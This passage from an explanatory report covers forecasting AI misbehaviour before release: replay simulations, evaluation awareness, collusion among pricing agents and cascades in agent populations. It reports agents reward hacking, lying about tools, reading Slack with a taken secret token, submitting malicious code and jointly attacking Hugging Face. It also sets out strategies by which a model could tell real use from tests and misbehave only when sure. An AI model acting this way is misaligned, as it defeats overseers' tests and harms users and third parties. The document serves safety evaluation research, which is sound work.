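| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average is weighted by the number of flagged replies in each category, so a few common behaviours largely determine it. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It wrongly predicted that fabricated facts, which a model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, would halve, when in fact they became more common. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, so 20 categories from one release seem too few to settle the question.

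Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. But a no-change forecast can't be far wrong when little changes, and before release nobody knows which categories will change much.

The simulation outperformed rate estimates based on the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

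The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but acts as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means exploiting how training scores a model without doing what its developers wanted. The answer may be right, but the user is misled about how the model got it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, but anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

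Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit in retrospect.

After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. At a billion replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur more than 28,000 times a day without exceeding that rate.

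### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{forecast}}$$

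The first fraction on the right compares the same model on the same kind of conversation in the real and simulated settings. If the simulation were perfect, this fraction would be 1, apart from chance. In the second fraction, only the conversations differ, because the forecast used conversations from GPT-5.2.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated setting. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. That is good news for the method, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people will ask. The repair won't improve every forecast, because the two errors sometimes partly cancelled, and removing one can then leave a larger total error.

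OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, so if the real rate of a behaviour was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse, and OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of that size make it hard to tell whether a predicted increase is real.

Replaying more recent conversations might also help. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, and now think the latest weeks may have been a better choice. However, some of the week-to-week variation was unrelated to users, because OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models.

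### Whether replays look like tests

Replays should make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual, because everything up to the new reply comes from a real conversation. Williams and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. For traditional evaluations, including coding benchmarks and mathematics exams, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

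Features of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py", made the traditional tests easy to spot. GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests mostly when users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Two other measures came from the model's reasoning while it worked. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.84% to 76% of samples from traditional tests. On all three measures, results from the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

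These results are good evidence that replays avoid the obvious clues, but weaker evidence about future models, because a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed. Clues are more likely when a model acts through tools, because the tester has to imitate the tools' responses too.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent that fixes software may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services. By the time of a replay, the files have changed and the services may respond differently. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would solve this, but the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict.

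Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the original result. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how tools responded in other conversations, and use read-only access to network services.

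To measure realism, the researchers showed a version of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. When the simulator had no extra information, the model picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four sources of information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even if a replay fools a judge, the agent may misbehave at a different rate than it would in real use. OpenAI checked this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI could fully restore the code, so the method may work less well when more of the original environment is missing.

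### Public conversations as a substitute

Replays are hard for outsiders to run because only the company that holds private conversations can access them. WildChat, a public alternative, contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right half the time.

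Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between rates of misaligned behaviour on WildChat conversations and in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate it. Old conversations can evidently reveal a new misbehaviour if they contain the situation that triggers it.

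Errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was larger for some categories, particularly concealed uncertainty.

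Researchers can also use public data to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to check whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations about serious risks, the rankings from the two methods were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

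The agreement might mean that ordinary conversations contain useful information about serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as overconfidence, that show up in both tests. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

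### From experiment to routine use

Replays grew out of what OpenAI called production evaluations, which Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll wrote about in December 2025. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of their categories of misalignment. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety report for that model, OpenAI still called its replays experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

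By July, replays had a larger role in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI replayed the same conversations with its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with GPT-5.5, so that faults in the simulation would affect both and partly cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that most other kinds of disallowed content would not change significantly. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These errors measure only how faithful the simulated setting was, because the conversations came from the same deployment that the replay was compared with.

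OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It said it would prioritise such checks in future. If the method changes with every release, the company never builds a record of successful forecasts, though the improvements may well have been worthwhile.

Coding agents provided a better test of the replay method. The replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use.

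OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in September the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as seriously objectionable or worse, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Assuming the monitor would have caught every case, the rule of three puts the rate of such actions below about one in 18,000 tasks.

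That assumption is doubtful because the monitor judges misalignment from the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because several models had produced the original traffic, OpenAI puts more weight on the finding that Astra's simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time. But Sol was the judge, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this check would miss tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

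### What past conversations leave out

Replays can't escape the arithmetic of rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which at a billion messages a day would still be 5,000 cases. Williams and colleagues suggest making failures more common in the sample and correcting for it, as the methods for estimating rare failures do.

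A larger sample of old conversations doesn't help with situations that never arose in them. If a company gives its chatbot the power to make payments, the old conversations won't show anyone asking it to pay a bill or trying to trick it into paying a false one. Researchers could add a simulated payment tool to the replays, but the model would have little reason to use it. New abilities can cause the same problem without any new tools, because people bring harder and riskier tasks to a model once they find that it can do them. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar GPT-5 models are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

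Ordinary use also rarely puts a model under unusual pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took actions outside the scope of the task, such as submitting malicious code to an open-source project. OpenAI's replays of everyday coding had found nothing at the highest level of severity. The two results are compatible, since such situations would rarely come up in a random sample of office work. Astra often considered that the institute's setting might be simulated, so it is unclear how far the institute's result applies to real systems.

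Williams and colleagues also excluded from the sample business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. People with something to hide may be more likely to use temporary chats, which would make the forecasts too low for the worst requests.

A forecast that matches real use perfectly may still be a poor measure of harm if the grader is poor. The same grader produces both the forecast and the measurement after release, so if it misses subtle manipulation before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate.

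Each replay also stops after one turn by the new model, so nobody reacts to what it says. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown failures from how users respond, but those responses don't exist until the model is in use. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for the 20 behaviours they tracked, but a model that slowly makes people dependent on it would be harder to catch, because the earlier replies in each conversation come from its predecessor.

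The replays also run independently, so they can't reveal harm that arises only when many copies act at once, as when the savings agents all sell together.

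## Behaviour that arises only among many interacting systems

The crash caused by the savings agents would be obvious at full scale, but testing one copy does not reproduce the conditions that thousands of copies create for one another.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game to show how much a group can differ from its members. The game had 24 agents running the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, the whole population settled on one letter, and so did populations of 200.

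Some letters became the population's shared choice more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By its third round, it picked M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, picked M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, picked Q next only 45% of the time. Each agent's choice becomes part of another agent's history, so asymmetries like this build up until the population favours M.

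A test of one agent with an empty history would have found no bias. But the researchers traced the bias by giving single agents made-up histories, so testing one agent can work if the tester supplies the situations a group would produce.

The team then added committed agents, which always gave the letter that the population had not settled on. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A tipping point measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the tipping point of another.

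Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data, and the team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The objection hardly matters to a tester, since a group bias that came from training data would still appear in deployment.

The naming game is an example of feedback, in which one agent's output changes what another agent does. Large deployments can also cause harm because the copies share a fault, or because people and institutions slowly change around them, and these three mechanisms need different tests.

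### Copies that fail together

Suppose 10,000 companies use copies of the same model to screen payments, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies fail every day, which banks can probably handle. If every failure comes from one shared fault, all 10,000 copies fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. A test of one copy gives a failure rate of 1% in both cases.

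For n copies that each fail with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two copies. With no correlation, the number of failures typically varies by about 10 around its average of 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, it varies by about 315.

Shared faults don't require the copies to interact, so testers can look for them with two copies. If each copy fails on one day in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. With a correlation of 0.1, both will fail about once in 900 days. It is harder to find out what the copies will have in common in real use. A software update or a news story can reach all of them on the same morning, and a test that gives each copy separate inputs would miss any failures this causes.

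### Agents that raise one another's prices

Pricing is the best-studied case of feedback between AI agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent could see both prices but had no other way to communicate. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, without any suggestion that it cooperate or any indication that its competitor was an AI.

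Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the level that competition would normally produce. Under the set that put more emphasis on profit, the two sellers' combined profits were close to those of a monopoly. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 because it was the best of the models they tried at setting prices for a seller with no competitors. That single-agent test showed that GPT-4 could set prices well, but it did not reveal that two GPT-4 sellers would overcharge customers.

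To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the agents had probably kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The researchers report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Adding sellers can nearly eliminate collusion between AI pricing agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents running DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when there were two of them and 36% more when there were three. With four agents the excess fell to 11%, and with five to 3%. Differences between agents usually reduced the excess too. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered it to 10%, and giving one agent less data about its rival's prices lowered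 it to 7%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A trial with two or three identical agents would therefore overstate the danger in a market with five sellers.

The software around the model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of connecting language models to a market for identical products. Agents that saw the raw price history and set one price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and updated a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who audits only the model and its instructions could miss the problem.

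Some evidence comes from real shops, although it involves older pricing software. A study of German petrol stations, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, so a trial at a single station would have missed the increase.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. US regulators attributed it to a nervous market and one very large automated sale of futures contracts. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. People still dispute how much of the crash that sale explains, but a test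 in which no other program reacted would have missed this feedback loop.

### Why a small group can stay quiet

A simple model shows how a trial with several agents can still mislead. Each agent in the model copies an action, such as selling stock, once the fraction of other agents that have taken it reaches that agent's threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used models like this in 1978 to explain riots. In this example, 1% of agents act unprompted, and the thresholds of the other 99% are spread evenly between 0 and 50%.

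In a trial of 10 agents, the chance that none of them is a starter is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Nine trials in ten therefore stay completely quiet. A population of 10,000 has about 100 starters. If x is the share of agents that have acted so far, the share after the next round is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.01 + 0.99 \times \min(2x,\,1)$$

The number of agents that have acted goes from 100 to 298, then 690, 1,466, 3,003 and 6,046. In the seventh round, everyone acts.

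A large population alone isn't enough to produce this effect. Suppose instead that the other 99% all have a threshold of 5%. In the population of 10,000, the 100 starters make up only 1%, so nobody follows them.

| Thresholds of the other 99% | Trial of 10 agents | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 50% | Quiet 90% of the time | All 10,000 act |
| All exactly 5% | Quiet 90% of the time | About 100 act |

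The large cascade happens because the agents are assumed to have different thresholds. The starters set off the most easily influenced agents, who set off slightly less easily influenced ones, and so on. If every threshold is 5%, the starters in the large population set off no one. A quiet trial of 10 agents is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't distinguish them. Noisy trials aren't much better. With thresholds of 5%, a single starter among 10 agents is 11% of the others, so all 10 act, and the trial suggests a danger that the large population doesn't have.

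Testing agents one at a time works better here than running a small group. A tester could tell each of 1,000 agents separately that 3% of the others had already sold. About 70 agents would sell if their selling thresholds were spread out, but only the 10 or so starters would if the thresholds were all 5%. This is a process test, because it measures how one agent responds to others, and the tester then calculates how the whole group would behave. It works only if agents respond to a made-up report as they would to a real one.

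### Measuring how strongly agents copy

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this kind of response in nine language models. They showed an agent a list of the opinions held by the other members of a group, usually of 50, and asked which of two opinions it supported. They did this for 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. Nearly all the results fitted one curve:

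$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\}$$

P is the chance that the agent picks opinion A, and m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone else supports B to 1 if everyone else supports A. The strength of copying is β, and h is the agent's own leaning towards A. The curve is a blurred threshold because P rises most steeply around one point.

The formula shows how a group can get stuck on an opinion its members don't favour. For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks A 69% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts on B, the group settles with about 94% still supporting B, because the majority's influence outweighs each agent's own leaning towards A. If h were above about 0.27, the group would switch to A.

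De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. When they started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered. In another experiment, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On one question, the group kept its new opinion afterwards.

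This is good evidence that testers can predict a group's behaviour from measurements of single agents, but weaker evidence of danger. The agents saw only a list of votes, without arguments or facts, and could reply only with an opinion. "Misaligned" here means that a group holds the opposite of the view it would normally reach, which can be harmless, as when the subject is cats and dogs.

### Agent populations with real tools

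Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) studied a more realistic population, an internal platform where more than 100 agents posted on forums, sent messages and traded on behalf of people. The testers had one agent post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. An agent that criticised the thread received more downvotes than upvotes. In another test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a group, and each disclosed private data.

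Microsoft Research states that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce these attacks. Such testing can't reproduce the whole chain, but a tester could send one agent a malicious message from a fake colleague and see whether it obeys. That test can't show how far the message would spread, which also depends on whom the agents contact and whether any resist. A small fraction of the agents on the platform adopted habits that limited the spread.

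The most serious case so far happened by accident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents together achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

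The HuggingFace incident looks a lot like a cascade. One of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

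Copying was probably not the only cause, since many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and so had a reason to cheat before they met. They also shared a false belief that a grader would inspect their transcripts. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication and improvise with whatever still works. Simon also points out that some agents used cryptographic signatures to check whom they were dealing with, but that these checks did not correct the false belief they all shared.

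### When people and institutions adapt

Widespread use can also change how people behave, and so change the conditions in which a system operates. Suppose 1% of a medical assistant's answers are wrong, and doctors check 90% of them and catch every error they check. Then 0.1% of answers are both wrong and uncorrected. If the doctors come to trust the assistant and check only 30%, that figure rises sevenfold, to 0.7%. Tests of the model alone would give the same score as before, because the model hasn't changed.

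Institutions can adapt to widespread use of AI even if the AI never makes a mistake. If only a few job applicants use a chatbot to write their cover letters, they benefit. But if everyone does, employers learn very little from a good letter, so they may stop reading letters and rely more on personal contacts. A trial with 100 applicants would show the benefit but not the change in how employers hire.

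Adoption is slow. Pricing software at German petrol stations raised margins only once a station's competitor adopted it too, which might be years after a successful trial at the first station. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, so markets in which every seller uses AI are probably becoming more common.

There is much less evidence on slow change than on feedback, because researchers can't speed up how people change. Fast changes are easier to notice, as when users complained about a flattering update to GPT-4o and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A hospital using the medical assistant could insert a few known errors each month into records that can't affect a patient, and count how many the doctors catch. This would reveal a decline in checking before it caused much harm, but only after the hospital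 had started using the assistant.

### The argument against testing only the model

Vishwarupe and colleagues generalise from their two clinical systems, which share a model but behave differently. They write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

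They also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that only tests of models by themselves are cheap and uniform enough to compare laboratories. They reply that comparable numbers aren't useful if they measure the wrong thing, and suggest testing every model inside the same few sets of scaffolding. This seems sensible, though a company's own scaffolding may be quite different.

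Another objection is that companies already monitor their products in use. The reply is that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether its users can tell when it is wrong. This reply works well for companies that track only clicks, but less well for OpenAI, which measures lying and other misbehaviour in real conversations.

The remaining objections concern the audit. Critics might say that it covered too few benchmarks, so Vishwarupe and colleagues added five to the original 11 and found the same gaps. Critics might also say that the criteria came from research on human–computer interaction and were bound to find the gaps that field cares about. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that other criteria would give a different audit, but the argument about B doesn't depend on the audit.

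Although M doesn't determine B, tests of M may still be strong evidence about some kinds of harm, as when a model can't answer questions about biology.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider one product at a time, but their argument is stronger for populations of agents. When many agents interact, each agent's context includes the others, and their behaviour depends on what it does. Even a perfect test of one complete product with real users would miss these interactions if the other agents were absent. Bichler and colleagues' pricing agents show both problems, because the outcome depended on the scaffolding and on the competitor.

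### How large a simulated population must be

Running thousands of language models together is expensive. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a less expensive method for the naming game with two words. An agent that remembers at most five rounds can have only 1,365 histories, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history and stored the probabilities. They could then simulate huge populations by looking up these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

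As populations grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word, until the outcome was certain. Two agents were enough for this with one model and pair of words, but another combination needed about 10,000. In one case, single Llama agents preferred one word but groups of six or more favoured the other, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

A tester can double the population until the results stop changing, but stopping too early is risky. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, but extending that trend to five sellers would have given a badly wrong prediction. Calculations like those of Flint and colleagues are safer because they also predict what happens in an infinitely large population. But they only work for agents with short memories and few choices, which rules out an agent that reads email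 and writes code.

It is harder to know whether simulated agents predict real ones. Flint and colleagues' shortcut predicts how language models behave in the same game, which is much easier than predicting a market. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data because companies only recently started using language models for pricing. There is some evidence from the German petrol stations, where the effect depended on what competitors used, as it did in the simulations. Simulated agents also seem to be poor substitutes for people, since the tipping point in the naming game was about 25% for humans but ranged from 2% to 67% for models.

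Researchers could test such simulations the way OpenAI tested its replays, by registering a forecast and comparing it with what happens. For example, before a second shop in a town starts using an AI pricing agent, they could publish a prediction of how much prices in the town will change.

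## Systems that can tell a test from the real thing

A forecast from simulated agents is only useful if real agents behave as the simulated ones did. An AI model might behave differently in deployment if it can tell deployment from a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, in a given interaction, that it is being tested.

### Why a harmless test looks different

Testers can remove many of the clues that give a test away, such as exam-style questions or a company that obviously doesn't exist. But they can't let an untrusted model do real damage, and a deployed agent can do real damage because it must be able to affect the world to be useful. Researchers call this unavoidable difference between testing and deployment the safe-to-dangerous shift.

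Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and in a test its payments don't reach anyone. The agent could check whether it was in a test by paying a supplier one pound and asking for a receipt. The testers could fake the receipt, but then they would also have to fake whatever the agent checked next. They could let the payment through instead, but each real payment makes the test more dangerous as well as more realistic.

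The shift also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure before release. Checking directly whether a model can tell tests from real situations requires putting it in some real situations, which means releasing a model that nobody trusts yet. Testers could instead build a pretend test and a pretend deployment, but both would have to be harmless, so a capable model could correctly recognise both as tests, behave well in both, and misbehave after release.

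Indirect measures have similar problems. A model that can recognise tests might deny it when asked. Its written reasoning or internal activity might reveal the ability, but checking that these signals are accurate requires data from real use. Showing a model transcripts of real conversations, as OpenAI did with its replays, is safe, but a model that only reads a transcript can't gather more evidence about whether it is being tested.

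If developers could reliably measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, they could improve their tests until no model could recognise them, then train models on those tests to remove the bad behaviour they revealed. That would solve much of the problem of making AI safe, so such a measure is likely to be hard to find.

### People as a stand-in for the model

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes having trusted people check whether a test can be distinguished from real use. These red-teamers would work through a series of sessions, some in a copy of the test and some in a working environment with real coding tools and internet access. They would look for clues, such as whether the tools return plausible results, and then guess which environment they were in. If skilled people can't tell, a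 model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

Language models are better than people at inferring from small details of a text who wrote it and why, which is one part of this task. In the proposal's second step, the testers therefore label each red-team transcript as test or real and train the model itself to sort them. This step is safe because the model takes no actions during the training, and a model of expert ability or below is unlikely to be able to resist learning the task.

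This method could still underestimate the model's awareness, because the people finish exploring before the model reads anything. A model working alone might notice a subtle clue early and use it to decide where to look next. Other differences between people and models matter less. For instance, a person might notice that a simulated colleague answers too quickly, while a model has little sense of time. That would make the estimate too high, which is the safer error.

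The post compares this method with three cheaper ones:

| What explores the environment | Evidence it gives | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a classifier reads only the prompt) | Weak | None | Low |
| A weaker model already in use | Somewhat stronger | Slight | Fairly low |
| Human red team | An upper bound on awareness | Safe | High |
| The untrusted model itself | A direct measurement | Highest | Fairly low |

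A commenter on the post raised what seems to be the most serious objection, which is that a model may need only one convincing real situation, and a large deployment might offer a billion chances to find one. By the rule of three, if red-teamers explored 300 real sessions and were never sure that one was real, the share of unmistakably real sessions could still be as high as 1%, or ten million in a billion sessions.

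Even a good bound from the proposed method wouldn't rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, because a scheming model could use other strategies. The method also isn't meant for AI far beyond human ability.

### Being sure about 1% of real situations

Vojta Kovarik and colleagues (2026), in *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, argue for focusing on deployment awareness rather than evaluation awareness. Deployment awareness is a model's recognition, in a given interaction, that it is in real use and not a test. A misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers', doesn't need to recognise tests, because it can behave well by default and misbehave only when it has strong evidence that an opportunity is real.

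Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day, and 1% of them contain so much detail that the model is sure they are real. It is never sure of this in a test. If it misbehaves only when it is sure, it will pass a test of 1,000 tasks, or of a billion, and then misbehave 10,000 times a day in deployment. A safe model would be just as likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the model is safe.

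A model that misbehaves unless it recognises a test is much easier to catch. Even if it recognises 99% of tests, its chance of getting through 1,000 of them without misbehaving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

| When the model misbehaves | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Misbehaviour per million real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unless it recognises a test, which it does 99% of the time | 0.004% | 1,000,000 |
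| Only when sure the task is real (1% of real tasks and no tests) | 100% | 10,000 |
| As above, but wrongly sure in 1 test in 10,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| At random, in 1 task in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |

A model doesn't need either kind of awareness to use the random strategy. It only needs to know that real tasks will greatly outnumber tests, but it would have to carry out the plan without revealing it in its reasoning.

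Average measures of awareness can easily miss a model that is sure about 1% of real tasks. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, shows that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment is limited by how much its internal state reveals about which one it is in. Standard probability theory gives a simple version of this limit:

$$\bigl|P(\text{harm}\mid\text{real}) - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{test})\bigr| \le 2a - 1$$

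Here a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier for distinguishing tests from real situations using the model's internal state, when the two are equally common. At a = 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance, so the model must behave the same way in both.

In the example, the best classifier spots the 1% of real tasks that are unmistakable and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 50.5%. Most testers would think it was only guessing, and they would need about 38,000 cases for a 50% chance of showing otherwise. Yet a system that can recognise just those tasks could cause harm in 1% of real use and never in tests. Testers would learn more by counting the cases in which a classifier is almost certain than by averaging its accuracy over all cases.

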